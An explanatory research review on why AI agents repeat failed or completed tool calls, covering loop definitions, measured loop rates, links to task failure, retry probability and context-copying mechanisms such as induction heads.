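# Why autonomous agents retry failed actions, and how to train them to track their attempts

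## When is repeating an action a mistake?

An AI agent, as engineers now use the term, is a language model that works through a task in steps. At each step it writes a request to a software tool, reads what the tool returns and chooses what to do next. People use agents to edit code, search the web and operate other programs. Agents commonly make the mistake of resending a request that has already failed or redoing work they have finished, even though the record of the earlier attempt is in the text they have just read. But repeating an action can be reasonable when conditions may have changed, such as when a dropped connection may have come back or a running job may have ended.

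*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a mistaken repeat. The agent ran on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in CodeGym, a set of coding puzzles that an agent solves by calling tools. Its task was to count clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool finds an online server that the agent has not yet visited, and another marks a server as visited. The agent searched from row 3, column 0, and got back the cell 3,0. After some other useful work, it ran the same search twice more and got 3,0 both times. The result could not change because the agent had not marked that server as visited. Later in the run it did mark the cell, which broke the loop and gave Chen and colleagues a training example.

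### The agent's cycle

Every agent works in much the same way as the one in that run. Ordinary software, called the harness, surrounds the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first combines the standing instructions, the list of available tools and the user's request into an input, which it sends to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is text that names a tool and its arguments. If it returns a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the call and its result (known as the observation) to the input, and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another call.

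Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, puts the update in one line:

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

Here C is the context, meaning everything in the model's input, a is the action, o is the observation, and ⊕ means "append". Only the context passes from one step to the next. Codex doesn't rely on state stored from the previous request, so the harness sends the whole conversation every time. The model's weights don't change during a run. The server-counting agent could therefore use its first search only if the text of that search and its result was still in the context. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) points out that a failed call, too, reaches the model only as more text in its history.

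That history keeps growing. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for one query. Harnesses therefore compact the history by replacing older parts with something shorter. Codex does this once the conversation passes a set length. The harness in the server run did it at 4,096 tokens. It kept the instructions, the task and the six most recent messages, and had the same model summarise everything in between. It had already compacted thirteen turns before the agent first searched for 3,0. Harnesses compact long runs repeatedly, and *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each new compaction works on the output of the earlier ones, so it can only discard more information.

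A model's policy is the rule by which it picks its next action from its history, and training changes that policy. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example outputs, such as the tool calls from runs that solved the task. Preference training uses a preferred and a rejected output for the same input and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning lets the model act, scores the results with a reward, and makes the actions that led to high scores more probable.

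### What counts as a looping action

Chen and colleagues give the bad kind of repeat an exact definition. Take the tool call aₜ at step t and the observation oₜ that it returned. Normalise the call, so that differences in spacing or in the order of the arguments do not count, and write the result κ(aₜ). The signature of the step is the pair

xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ)

and step t is a looping action if xₜ = xᵢ for some earlier step i < t. The earlier step can lie anywhere in the run, and the two observations must match byte for byte. In the server run this makes the second and third searches looping actions, and leaves the first alone.

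The condition on the observation matters because a repeated call can be informative. In Qwen3-8B's CodeGym runs with compaction, 24.9% of steps were looping actions, and another 10.6% repeated an earlier call but returned something new. A rule based only on the call would have wrongly counted this second group, about three in ten of the repeated calls, as looping actions.

Other definitions require more repetitions. The stuck detector in OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents, triggers when the same action returns the same observation four times or ends in an error three times. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts executions of each state-action pair, starting from the third. The DeLoop rule classifies a whole run as looping after a second identical search, which this rule would not count. Loop rates from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking how each rate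 was calculated.

The DeLoop definition misses near repeats, which are calls that differ in wording but repeat the same attempt. For example, a programmer can run the same test with `pytest tests/foo/test_bar.py`, `python -m django test foo.test_bar` or `python tests/runtests.py foo.test_bar`. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) maps all three commands to a single test before counting repeats, whereas a comparison of normalised calls would treat them as unrelated. For the same reason, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) use a looser criterion in *CARE-PO* and count a call as repeated when it closely matches an earlier one in tool, arguments and return.

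The looser criterion doesn't suit every setting because it also counts ordinary exploration. Chen and colleagues measured near-duplicates, meaning calls to the same tool with different arguments that either returned an identical observation or differed only by a small edit. These made up 34.3% of Qwen3-8B's actions under compaction, more than exact loops did. With the full history in view, however, the odds of failure were only 0.68 times as high for tasks with near-duplicates as for tasks without them. That is unsurprising on a grid, where searching means trying neighbouring cells. This is a decent argument for the exact rule in CodeGym, but it doesn't show that near repeats are harmless in general, because the count includes both an agent that probes a new cell and one that tries a fifth spelling of a file name that doesn't exist.

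The definition handles two-action cycles better. Suppose an agent alternates between actions A and B, and each keeps returning the same result. From the third step on, every step has a signature that occurred earlier, so the definition flags them all, though it does not identify them as one pattern. Similarly, *Stop Going in Circles* may count one alternating cycle as two loops, one for each action. OpenHands has a separate rule for this alternation, which takes effect after six cycles. The exact definition misses cycles whose observations change every round, even if only a timestamp differs.

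Re-execution means repeating a step that has already succeeded. The definition covers it only when the tool happens to return the same observation both times. If an agent twice marks a server as visited and gets the same confirmation each time, the second call counts as a looping action. But if it places an order twice, the second call doesn't count, because it returns a new order number and the observation is therefore new. So the repeats most likely to do damage outside the run, such as a second payment, are among those the definition is least likely to cover.

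The DeLoop definition can also make the opposite error and flag reasonable repetition, such as polling. An agent that has submitted a long job has good reason to check more than once whether it has finished. In the experiments of *Descriptive Dispatch of Computational Work* (2026), agents commonly checked a job's status twice, to see it move from pending to running. The definition does not flag the second check, because the answer changed, but would count it as a loop if the job were still pending. Some tools make repeated checks unavoidable. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) observes that splitting a long operation into a submission tool and a status tool forces the agent to make extra calls, but does not specify when or how often it should check.

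Legitimate polling can still be wasteful. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 monitoring tasks in simulated web applications, such as watching a jobs page for a certain kind of post. Some agents had a tool that sleeps for a chosen time, after which the agent checks the page again. Others had a tool that waits until the page meets a condition. On tasks stretched to 40 minutes, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 56% of the tasks with the sleep tool and 69% with the conditional one, and they cost about ten times as much with the sleep tool ($4.65 against $0.48).

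### When a retry is worth making

Whether to repeat a failed call depends first on why it failed. Woo and colleagues sort errors by what the agent should do next. If a service returns error 503, it is temporarily unavailable, and the agent should send the same call again. If an edit fails because a required field is empty, the agent should correct the call and send it again. If a service returns error 403 because it requires an access token, the agent should stop and tell the user. For a fourth group, which includes errors such as a missing file, they prescribe no single action because the right one depends on the context.

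Agents repeat actions too often in some situations and too rarely in others. When Woo and colleagues left a transient error in the tool's output and gave no further guidance, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did. Training a model never to repeat an action would make it even less likely to retry after such errors.

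Often the error text does not show whether a fault is transient, so the agent has to judge from what has happened so far. Suppose that after a first failure, the fault is equally likely to be transient or deterministic. A transient fault clears with probability 0.5 at each retry, while a deterministic one makes the same call fail until something changes. Three failed retries have probability 0.5³ = 1/8 if the fault is transient and 1 if it is deterministic, so after them the probability that the fault is transient is (1/8) / (1 + 1/8) = 1/9. The next identical retry works only if the fault is transient and clears this time, which has probability 1/9 × 1/2 = 1/18.

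| Retries that have failed | Chance the fault is transient | Chance the next retry works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1/10 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 1/18 |

If success is worth ten times the resources a retry uses, the first two retries are worth making, the third breaks even and the fourth is a mistake. The text of the call is identical in all four cases, and only the number of earlier failures differs.

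The chance that a retry will work also depends on the starting odds. If the error is a 503 and the agent can be 95% confident that the fault is transient, then after three failed retries the next one still has about a 35% chance of working. Waiting also helps, since a busy server is more likely to have recovered after a minute than after a millisecond. Ordinary software has long taken both into account. Microsoft's *Retry pattern*, a guide for programmers of cloud services, describes three responses to a fault (cancel, retry at once, retry after a delay) and recommends increasing the delay between retries, up to a maximum number of attempts. In its general guidance on transient faults, Microsoft adds that the application has to track how many times it has retried. A conventional program does that with a counter, but an agent without one in its harness has only its history. If compaction has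 dropped the three failures from that history, the calculation starts again from the top row. The chance of success then looks like 1/4 every time, so another retry always seems worthwhile.

The calculation also shows a limit of the DeLoop definition, which labels a retry by its outcome. A first retry with a 1/4 chance of success may be a good decision, but the definition counts it as a loop if it fails with the same error message and not if it succeeds and returns a new observation. This probably matters little in CodeGym, where tool outputs depend on the state of a puzzle and not on an unreliable network. For agents that work with live services, the definition will count some reasonable retries as loops because they happened to fail.

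All of this assumes that a failed call did nothing, which is not a safe assumption after a timeout. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) describes three possibilities when an agent asks a service to create something, such as a software release, gets no reply, looks up the release and finds nothing. The request may have failed before it ran, it may still be running, or it may have finished without the release showing up in the lookup yet. A plain retry completes the task in the first case but creates a duplicate in the other two, while giving up leaves the task undone in the first.

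Their rule allows a retry if there is proof that the original attempt ended without effect and cannot take effect later. It also allows one if the service guarantees that a repeat will not act twice, usually through an identifying key that the agent resends with the same request. An operation is idempotent when running it twice has the same effect as running it once, so an agent can safely retry it. For other operations, *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) has the harness check whether the intended result already exists before it lets the agent try again. That is sound advice, though in the case Liu and colleagues describe, a single check that finds nothing would not be enough to justify a retry.

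### What tracking attempts requires

To decide whether to repeat an action, an agent needs to know what it has tried, what resulted, and whether anything relevant has changed since. Its calls and their results are in the history unless compaction has removed them. But relevant changes usually aren't recorded anywhere, so the agent has to infer whether any have occurred.

For coding agents, the relevant change is often easy to identify. Rerunning a test is normally a new experiment only if the agent has edited the code since the last run. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* therefore looks for repeated tests only between one edit and the next, and finds that between 48% and 73% of them come immediately after the previous run of the same test. Some of these repeats come from an agent trying to find the command that starts the test properly, in which case the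 changed command is the relevant change. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) applies the same idea to reading, and treats an agent as stalled if it rereads the same material without making an edit.

The server run is a harder case. The agent did a lot of work on the task between the two searches, so if it had checked only whether anything had changed, it would have had reason to search again. But none of that work marked the server at 3,0. To predict that the search would return the same cell, the agent had to recognize that the result depended on its use of another tool, and notice that it had not yet made that call.

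## How often do agents loop, and do loops go with failure?

Researchers saw repetition in some of the earliest tests of language models as agents. *AgentBench* (2023) sorted runs into five categories by how they ended. One of these, "Task Limit Exceeded", covers runs in which the agent reached the maximum number of turns without solving the task or repeated itself for many turns. According to Chen and colleagues, repetition was the main reason runs fell into this category.

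METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran into the same problem that year. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) gave each of four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude 12 tasks, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet. For one agent, more than half of the uncompleted tasks ended in a repetitive loop. Several agents got stuck while browsing the web, including one that kept clicking the wrong element on a hosting company's site. The test had only 48 runs, and Kinniment and colleagues warned that the loops might depend on small changes to the model's settings or the harness.

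### How common repetition is now

Chen and colleagues report the recent figures that are easiest to interpret, because they use a fixed rule to decide what counts as looping. They count a run as looping if it contains at least one looping action. On 300 CodeGym tasks, with the full history available to the model, the loop rate ranged from 21.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters fell between 26.0% and 33.3%, and the 14-billion model had the highest rate of the three. Compaction raised the rate for six of the seven models tested with and without it.

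A run counts as looping if it contains a single repeat, so these rates can make looping seem more constant than it is. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of its full-history runs, but only 6.6% of its actions in those runs were looping actions.

Loop rates also differ widely between tasks. Qwen3-8B looped on 22.4% of 830 web research questions in BrowseComp-Plus, in 55.2% of runs in the text-based household games of ALFWorld, and in 96.5% of runs in ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments. Chen and colleagues used a different repeat detector for each of the last two, so small differences between environments mean little, but the detectors alone probably don't explain a gap as wide as 22% to 97%. The model also completed only 3.5% of the ScienceWorld tasks.

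Ye and colleagues looked for waste more broadly. They collected 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, on GAIA, a set of questions that an agent answers with tools such as web search and Python. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, labelled a call removable if the agent could have skipped it or merged it with a neighbouring call. It labelled 68.0% of all calls removable, including at least one in 183 of the runs (82.8%). The larger agent did only slightly better than the smaller one, with removable calls in 80.2% of its runs against 85.7%.

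The 82.8% figure covers more than loops, since removable calls also include searches that returned nothing relevant and extra checks of facts the agent had already confirmed. Many are removable only in hindsight, because an agent can't know that a search will fail until it has tried it. Close repeats of an earlier call appeared in 116 runs (52% of the sample).

The judge seems reliable on that narrower category. In a separate labelling of 7,964 calls, a mechanical test for near-duplicates flagged 1,307, and the judge had labelled 96.9% of those as repeats. So it seldom misses a close repeat, but this check doesn't measure how often it wrongly labels other calls as repeats.

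*ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated environments whose rules they had to discover. In one, the agent must turn on all the lights, but each switch works only if certain other lights are on or off, and the agent isn't told which ones. Xu and colleagues reviewed by hand 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of the stronger models of early 2026. In 13 of them (28%) they found "behavior stagnation", meaning that the agent kept trying invalid actions despite explicit feedback that they had failed. More often, the agent settled too early on a poor strategy (38 runs) or failed to use evidence it had already gathered (27 runs). A run could have several of these problems.

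Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the most capable models in these samples, and stronger ones have since come out, so these rates are not estimates for the best models at the end of 2026.

The remaining figure comes from MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), MAST is based on more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven software frameworks and has 14 kinds of failure. One is step repetition, where an agent repeats earlier steps without making progress. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies MAST to agents that conduct investigations, puts step repetition at 15.7%.

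The 15.7% is more likely to be step repetition's share of all the failures that annotators labelled than the share of runs with a repeat, because the same paper reports step repetition in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. The 15.7% also appears to come from the original MAST data, although *Think Locally, Explain Globally* presents it as a result from its own runs.

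### Why the figures cannot be pooled

These numbers can't simply be averaged into one estimate of how often agents repeat themselves, because the answer depends heavily on how repetition is defined. Chen and colleagues show this by applying five definitions to the same full-history runs of Qwen3-8B on 300 CodeGym tasks. They also compared the odds of failure for tasks with and without each kind of repetition.

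| What counts as repetition | Share of tasks with at least one case | Odds of failure relative to tasks with none |
|---|---|---|
| Same call, same result (a looping action) | 28.6% | 1.62 |
| Same call, new result | 30.0% | 2.00 |
| Same tool with different arguments, where the result is identical or the edit is small | 75.7% | 0.68 |
| Different call, but a result already in the context | 52.3% | 0.69 |
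| Arguments that switch from A to B and back within three calls | 3.3% | 3.10 |

This agent repeats itself on 3% or 76% of tasks, depending on how repetition is defined. The definition also affects whether repetition is associated with more failure or less. The alternating pattern has the strongest link to failure, but it is so rare that its ratio of 3.10 is based on very few runs.

Studies also count different units. Chen and colleagues report the share of runs with a loop, while the MAST figure seems to be a share of failures. Xu and colleagues also measure a "loop ratio", the share of actions that an agent spends on immediate, unproductive repeats in the same state. This ratio would leave out the second search in the server-counting run because the agent did other work between the two searches.

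The 13 cases of stagnation come only from failed runs, so they can't show whether successful runs of Gemini 3 Pro Preview had fewer. Some studies also use "loop" to mean something other than a repeated action. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025), which is based on a reading of 900 runs by three models, lists "generation loops" among the signs of fragile execution, but the term seems to refer to a model repeating text within a single response.

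### Looping runs fail more often

Exact loops are consistently linked with failure. Chen and colleagues split six models' CodeGym runs by whether the run contained a looping action. All of these runs used compaction, which began at 4,096 tokens for the Qwen models and 1,400 for the Gemini models.

| Model | Runs | Failure rate with a loop | Failure rate without a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,500 | 84.9% | 67.7% |
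| Qwen3-14B | 400 | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 300 | 61.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 300 | 51.3% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 300 | 41.4% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 300 | 47.6% | 11.7% |

The gap in failure rate between looping and loop-free runs is widest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose looping runs failed about four times as often. Qwen3-8B failed most tasks with or without loops, which left less room for a difference.

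Repeated calls were also associated with failure in the GAIA runs of Ye and colleagues. Among runs with a repeated call, 68.1% ended in a wrong answer, compared with 42.2% of runs with a call that added nothing new. One run can contain both kinds of call, so the groups overlap and the true difference may be larger. In ordinary tests on GAIA, the two models answered about 60% and 49% of questions wrongly. If the 221 runs are typical, failure is associated with close repeats but has little to do with needless calls in general.

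The Gemini 3 Flash runs in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* are an exception, because step repetition was more common in the successful ones. The paper suggests that some repetition may be natural when exploring a problem. This seems plausible for investigations, where an agent often returns to the same evidence, and it fits the CodeGym result that near-duplicates go with success.

### Why the link does not show that loops cause failure

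Hard tasks could cause both loops and failures, even if loops did no harm. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard. On easy tasks it loops 10% of the time and fails 10% of the time, on hard tasks both rates are 60%, and within each group looping has no effect on the outcome. Of every 100 runs, 35 will have a loop, and 53% of those 35 will fail, because 30 of them are on hard tasks. Only 20 of the 65 runs without a loop are on hard tasks, so just 25% of the 65 will fail. Difficulty alone therefore produces nearly the same gap as the table shows for Gemini 3.1 Flash.

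There is good evidence that something like this happens in CodeGym. Compaction began only when a run became long enough, which happened on 139 of the 300 tasks for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen and colleagues' loop rates imply that those tasks account for about 86 of the model's 103 looping runs, but only about 53 of its 197 loop-free runs. So the table largely compares long runs with short ones. Compaction explains only part of the higher loop rate on the 139 tasks, because the same model with its full history still looped on 33% of them and on about 11% of the other 161.

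Run length also links looping to failure, because every extra step is another chance to loop. In the full-history runs of Qwen3-8B, looping actions made up 2.3% of the first five steps and 13.9% of steps 16 to 20. Some of that rise comes from selection, because a run that reaches step 16 is usually one the agent has not managed to finish. Under compaction, this model's looping runs were on average 10.5 actions longer than its loop-free runs but contained only 6.5 looping actions, so they would have been about four actions longer even without the loops.

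Repeated calls with a new result have a slightly stronger link with failure than repeated calls that return nothing new (2.00 against 1.62). We would expect the opposite if loops caused failure by wasting steps on information the agent already has. The difference makes more sense if both kinds of repeat are signs of a long or difficult task.

Compaction may also cause both looping and failure. If a summary leaves out a result the agent needs, the agent may repeat the call and may also get the answer wrong. Based on the failure rates under compaction, Qwen3-8B's odds of failure were about 2.7 times as high in looping runs as in other runs, compared with 1.62 times as high with the full history.

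An agent may also loop because it is already failing. Xu and colleagues found that models with a higher loop ratio solved fewer tasks, and took this as a sign that the models were not learning the hidden rules. When they told the models the rules, Gemini 3 Pro Preview went from solving 44% of the light puzzles to all of them. An agent that hasn't worked out why a switch does nothing has few good alternatives to pressing it again. Stopping the repetition would save some steps, but the agent would still not know the rule. The comparison between models is also limited because a weak model can be bad at many things at once.

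Still, loops can do damage when the number of steps is limited. Ye and colleagues allowed 20 calls per question. In their main tests, 17.6% of the untrained 9-billion-parameter model's runs ended with at least three near-duplicate calls in a row, and 15.6% used up all 20 calls. Almost all the runs that hit the limit gave a wrong answer. Repeating a search uses up calls that the agent could have used for something better, but it is unclear how many of these questions it would have answered if it had had calls left.

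The best way to find out whether loops cause failure is to reduce them and see whether success rises. Chen and colleagues did this by training models on their own loops, and their results allow a rough test. If loops caused the whole gap in failure rates, cutting Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1% should have raised its success rate by about 9 percentage points (51.2% of runs times a gap of 17.2 points). It rose by 0.8 points. For Qwen3-14B, the same calculation gives an expected gain of about 7 points, and the actual gain was 7.2.

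The match for the larger model is striking, but it is weak evidence that loops caused the whole gap, because training also nearly halved the length of its runs and may have improved its choices in other ways. The smaller model's result is just as ambiguous. Its runs shrank from 15 steps to fewer than 5, and answering too early on some tasks may have cancelled out a benefit from looping less.

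## Why can a recorded failure make the same action more likely?

When a tool call fails, the harness usually adds both the call and the error message to the history. The error message gives the model a reason to try something else, but language models also tend to repeat text that is already in their context, which now includes the failed call. In very small models, the text of the call can influence the next action far more than the error message does.

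### How models copy from their context

A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. With greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable one. Otherwise it draws a token at random according to these probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often the less probable ones come up. Temperature 0 amounts to greedy decoding.

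Some of the copying comes from induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues describe in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. In the simplest case, two heads in different layers work together. The first adds information about the previous token to each token's internal representation. The second, the induction head, uses this information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever token followed it. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", induction heads make "sat on the mat" more likely.

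The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens, so it also applies to a tool call that never appeared in training. Suppose an agent calls `find_contacts`, which fails because the tool's name is `find_contact`. The mechanism doesn't depend on whether the earlier text was correct, so the next time the agent starts to write the name, induction heads will make the wrong ending more likely, and then each further token of the old call.

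The evidence is strongest for small models. When Olsson and colleagues disabled the induction heads in small models, these became much worse at using their context, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the test on somewhat larger models, which had to predict artificial token sequences from earlier parts of the same sequence. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did far worse than before. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the mechanism is more complex in larger models.

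Each copy also makes another more likely. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, gave it a sentence repeated up to 100 times, and tracked the probability of each token. More than 90% of the tokens were more probable the second time the sentence appeared than the first. The probabilities rose with further copies, then levelled off. The model can't have learned this by imitating its training text, where only about 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before.

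The effect appeared even for sentences made of random words, but it was stronger for sentences that started with a high probability. A model's own output usually has a high probability, especially under greedy decoding, and this includes an agent's failed calls.

Induction heads are probably not the only cause of repetition. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) covers research that attributes repetition to induction heads dominating the model's output, and other research that found two separate mechanisms working in parallel.

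### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Errors in a model's history can also make it more prone to errors in general. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total of the numbers. The task needs no planning, and nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time.

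To separate the effect of past errors from the effect of a long context, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored each update on its own, so a model that added the right number to a wrong total still got credit. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose.

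Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as errors in the history increased. Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which write out their reasoning before each answer, were the exception. Their accuracy held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the preceding text, and that the models worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers.

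Sinha and colleagues looked for this in realistic tasks by reading other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and identifying agents that repeated earlier mistakes until the run failed. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld resemble self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because an agent can also repeat a mistake when it can't find an alternative.

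### Why reasoning models loop

Models that reason at length can get stuck in loops even without tools. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs looped on 62% of them, while Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking looped on 4.7%.

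Loops made of whole sentences usually began when the model got stuck. It started more and more sentences with words like "But" and "Wait", and rephrased the same ideas before it repeated itself exactly. Once exact repetition began, the model's uncertainty about the next token dropped almost to zero.

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) attribute looping to what the model failed to learn. They tested open reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest and counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token passage at least 20 times. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it had learned from, looped in 4%. The smaller model looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest.

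Their explanation rests on a short calculation. Suppose that at some point in a solution, the training examples take the right next step with probability 1 − p and go back to the start with probability p. Going back is easy to learn. The right step depends on the problem, and a weak model can't tell it apart from n − 1 other steps. Such a model does best in training by spreading the probability evenly, which gives

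P(go back) = p and P(each possible next step) = (1 − p)/n

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, going back has probability 0.3 and the right step only 0.7/5 = 0.14. Greedy decoding picks the most probable step, so the model goes back every time, although 70% of the moves in its training examples were forward. Pipis and colleagues trained a small model on a maze-like task with these numbers, and it did shuttle between the start and the first junction. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

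In a second version of the task, the model had to choose among five equally good paths and return to the junction after each wrong one. It tended to pick the same path again. Copying the earlier choice from the context could explain part of this repetition, but part came from a fixed preference in the model and would remain if the earlier choice were missing from the context. The evidence is that the model's second-ranked path also stayed the same in 60% of consecutive visits, and the model could not have copied it because greedy decoding writes only the top-ranked path.

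An agent can therefore repeat a failed call either by copying it from its history or by deriving it again from the same task and tools.

### Measuring the effect of a recorded failure

None of these experiments includes an error message that tells the model to stop. An agent normally gets one, and Gumaan set out to measure whether it helps. The method compares the probability of a failed call before the attempt with its probability after the harness has recorded the call and its error. Using the notation from the agent's cycle, with C for the context, a for the failed call and f for the error message, the corrective gain is

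G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C ⊕ (a, f))

where π(a | C) is the probability that the model writes a, given the context C. The gain is positive if the record makes the failed call less likely and negative if it makes the call more likely. The unit is the nat, and a change of one nat multiplies or divides the probability by about 2.7.

Recording a failure puts the text of the call into the context and also marks the call as failed. To separate the two effects, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral reply, n, which only confirms that the harness received the call:

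copying term = log π(a | C ⊕ (a, n)) − log π(a | C)

meaning term = log π(a | C ⊕ (a, f)) − log π(a | C ⊕ (a, n))

The two terms add up to −G. If the model interpreted the error correctly and acted on it, the meaning term would be negative enough to outweigh the copying term.

Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office, where the agent uses twelve tools to look up contacts, write files and schedule meetings. Gumaan created the failed calls by damaging correct ones in set ways, such as misspelling the tool's name or leaving out an argument, so every model faced the same kinds of mistakes.

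| Model | Rise in log-probability after the failure (−G) | Copying term | Meaning term | Failed call is the greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 23.9 | 21.7 | 2.2 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 18.6 | 16.1 | 2.5 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 13.9 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 21.5 | 18.3 | 2.8 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12.4 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 13.9 | 11.7 | 2.2 | 27% |

The record made the failed call more likely in all six models, and in at least 90% of cases for each model. The average rise is 17.4 nats for a whole call, or 1.03 nats per token, which makes a typical token about 2.8 times as likely. The copying term accounts for 83% of the rise. The meaning term is small and has the wrong sign, so the error message made a repeat slightly more likely. Gumaan suggests this is because the message has to name the tool and the argument again. For two of the models, the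 two terms don't add up exactly to the total rise, probably because Gumaan scored slightly different sets of cases.

A call can become millions of times more likely and still be unlikely, so these numbers don't directly measure how often an agent would repeat it. Gumaan therefore also compared four candidate actions: the failed call, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of their total probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

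The last column of the table shows how often greedy decoding would have repeated the failed call token for token. The average is 19%, compared with 0% before the failure, but nearly all of the repeats come from the three SmolLM2 models. Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B never repeated the call exactly, although the call had become more likely for them too.

The test may understate the problem in one respect. None of the models would have written these damaged calls with greedy decoding, so copying had to raise their probability from a very low starting point. In a real run, an agent with greedy decoding wrote the failed call because it was already the most likely option, and it will repeat the call unless the record makes it less likely relative to the alternatives.

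Gumaan repeated the measurement with three of the models on short Python programs that each contained a single error, using the real output of the Python interpreter. The rise was again about one nat per token. The meaning term was slightly negative this time, so the interpreter's message did make the faulty program less likely, but the copying effect was typically about 60 times as large.

### Is it really the text of the call?

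Recording a failed call made both it and the correct call more likely, but the failed call gained far more. The correct call gained 4.3 nats on average, and the gap between the two moved 13.1 nats in favour of the failed call. The correct call may have gained because copying makes everything that resembles the context more likely, and the correct call often differs from the failed one by a single word.

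In SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, most of this effect depends on the history containing the exact call that failed, rather than just any failed call. When Gumaan replaced the failed call in the history with a different wrong call that also failed, the original call became 13.7 nats less likely. The full effect in these two models averages about 19 nats. The share that depends on the exact call is probably higher than these figures suggest, because the substitute call had many words in common with the original.

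The neutral reply is a weaker point because "Call recorded" could suggest to the model that the step is done, which is also a reason not to repeat it. Copying still dominated when Gumaan used a reply that reports success instead, but that reply has the same problem. If these replies also discourage repetition, the measured copying term is too small, and the error message may discourage repetition more than the meaning term suggests. Either way, the record as a whole made the failed call more likely.

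Gumaan also varied how the harness reports the failure, using the same two models. Each figure is the change relative to the standard record.

| Change to the record | Change in log-probability of the failed call |
|---|---|
| Shorten the error to a category name | −0.3 |
| Add the tool's correct usage and a hint | −0.2 |
| Quote the failed call in the error message | +0.7 |
| Tell the model not to repeat failed calls | +0.1 |
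| Move the failure to an earlier point in the history | −0.9 |
| Record the same failure twice | +3.3 |
| Record the same failure three times | +4.0 |
| Replace the call with a short description of the failure | −16.4 |
| Replace the call with "attempt 1 failed" | −18.6 |

Better error messages made no measurable difference, even when they named the argument the model should have used. Quoting the call in the error seemed to have an effect on average, but almost all of it came from the smaller model. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the change was indistinguishable from zero.

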